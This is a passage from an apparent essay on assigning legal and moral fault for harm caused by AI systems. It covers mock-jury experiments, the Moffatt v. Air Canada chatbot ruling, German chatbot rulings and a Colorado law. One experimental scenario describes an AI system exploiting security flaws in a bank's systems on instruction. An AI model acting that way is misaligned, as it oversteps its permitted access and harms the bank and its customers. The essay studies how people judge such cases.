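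Some of this shift may also come from jurors simply changing their minds. The researchers reminded jurors of their earlier answers, which rules out simple forgetting, but no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. A shift of little more than one percentage point could count as misplaced fault if the AI's original share was small.

In a final round, jurors saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned of rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payment, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Jurors who had learned of such a rule moved a party across its threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not. One juror who knew the rule lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and did not mention the money. Because such changes were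 rare, they are only weak evidence that people choose their findings to suit the result they want.

### Using judgments to choose a partition

Both experiments show that people readily treat a developer as a candidate cause once somebody mentions it. That doesn't establish that the developer belongs in the model, because the researchers had already decided whom to ask about. In the bank stories with an explicit instruction, for example, the AI exploits security flaws in the bank's systems, yet participants were never asked to rate the bank. A modeller who used these ratings to divide endogenous from exogenous variables would be reproducing the researchers' choice of parties.

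In the mock trial closest to deception, a fan makes fake recordings in which a woman he admires cries that she has been kidnapped, one with an AI system and the others with traditional voice-cloning software, and shares them online. An unknown scammer plays one to her husband, who believes it and pays $100,000. Only the scammer intended the false belief, but he was never found and was not on the jurors' list. After the AI was removed, the average verdict put most of the fault on the fan, who knew nothing of the scam. That may be a reasonable way to divide fault among the parties in court, but it is not evidence of who deceived the husband.

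Neither experiment could have identified an intention to deceive. Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to rate intention, and the mock trials all concerned unintended harm. Even if participants had rated intention, their answers would have reflected the aims described in the story. In a real case, somebody has to establish each party's aims from prompts, test reports and sales forecasts.

Judgment data is more useful for choosing a norm. Halpern and Hitchcock appeal to research on the norms behind people's causal judgments, and the high ratings of developers that skipped safety tests suggest that people regard testing as a duty. Rankings are safer than exact numbers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors whether each party should and could have prevented the harm, jurors assigned at least as much fault to the party with more "yes" answers in 84% of comparisons. But they assigned two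 parties with identical answers shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts also work with a limited list of parties, since they decide claims against whoever has been sued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt sued only the airline. Moffatt's grandmother had died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets on that basis. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not cover completed trips.

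Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

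As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada wanted the chatbot's message treated as the only decision, with the company in the background. The tribunal instead treated the message as something the company had put on its website. It did not ask about the chatbot's aim or who had built it, and it did not need information about how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada had not provided.

The tribunal could leave these questions aside because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. None of this requires an intention to mislead, so the decision doesn't show that anyone deceived Moffatt, and citing it as a case of AI deception would be a mistake.

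Under the same elements, the shop operator whose employee misread the stock sheet could be liable if the mistake was careless, even though it deceived nobody. Conversely, an operator that wanted customers to believe the lie might escape this kind of claim. The tribunal measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the market value, so a customer who paid the normal price for one of forty identical items may have lost nothing.

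### German rulings in 2026

German courts have since reached similar results. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations its website chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party.

In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a warning to check the answers did not protect Google, and that the company plans to appeal.

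None of these cases divided fault between an operator and a separate developer, because Google and the companies in the mock trials had each built the system they deployed. When the operator and developer are separate companies, Nguyen and colleagues expect them to settle the division mostly by contract. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 leaves less for contracts to decide, although it covers discrimination and not false statements. When an automated system materially influences a decision that leads to a discrimination claim, the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, so the conduct of both has to be examined.
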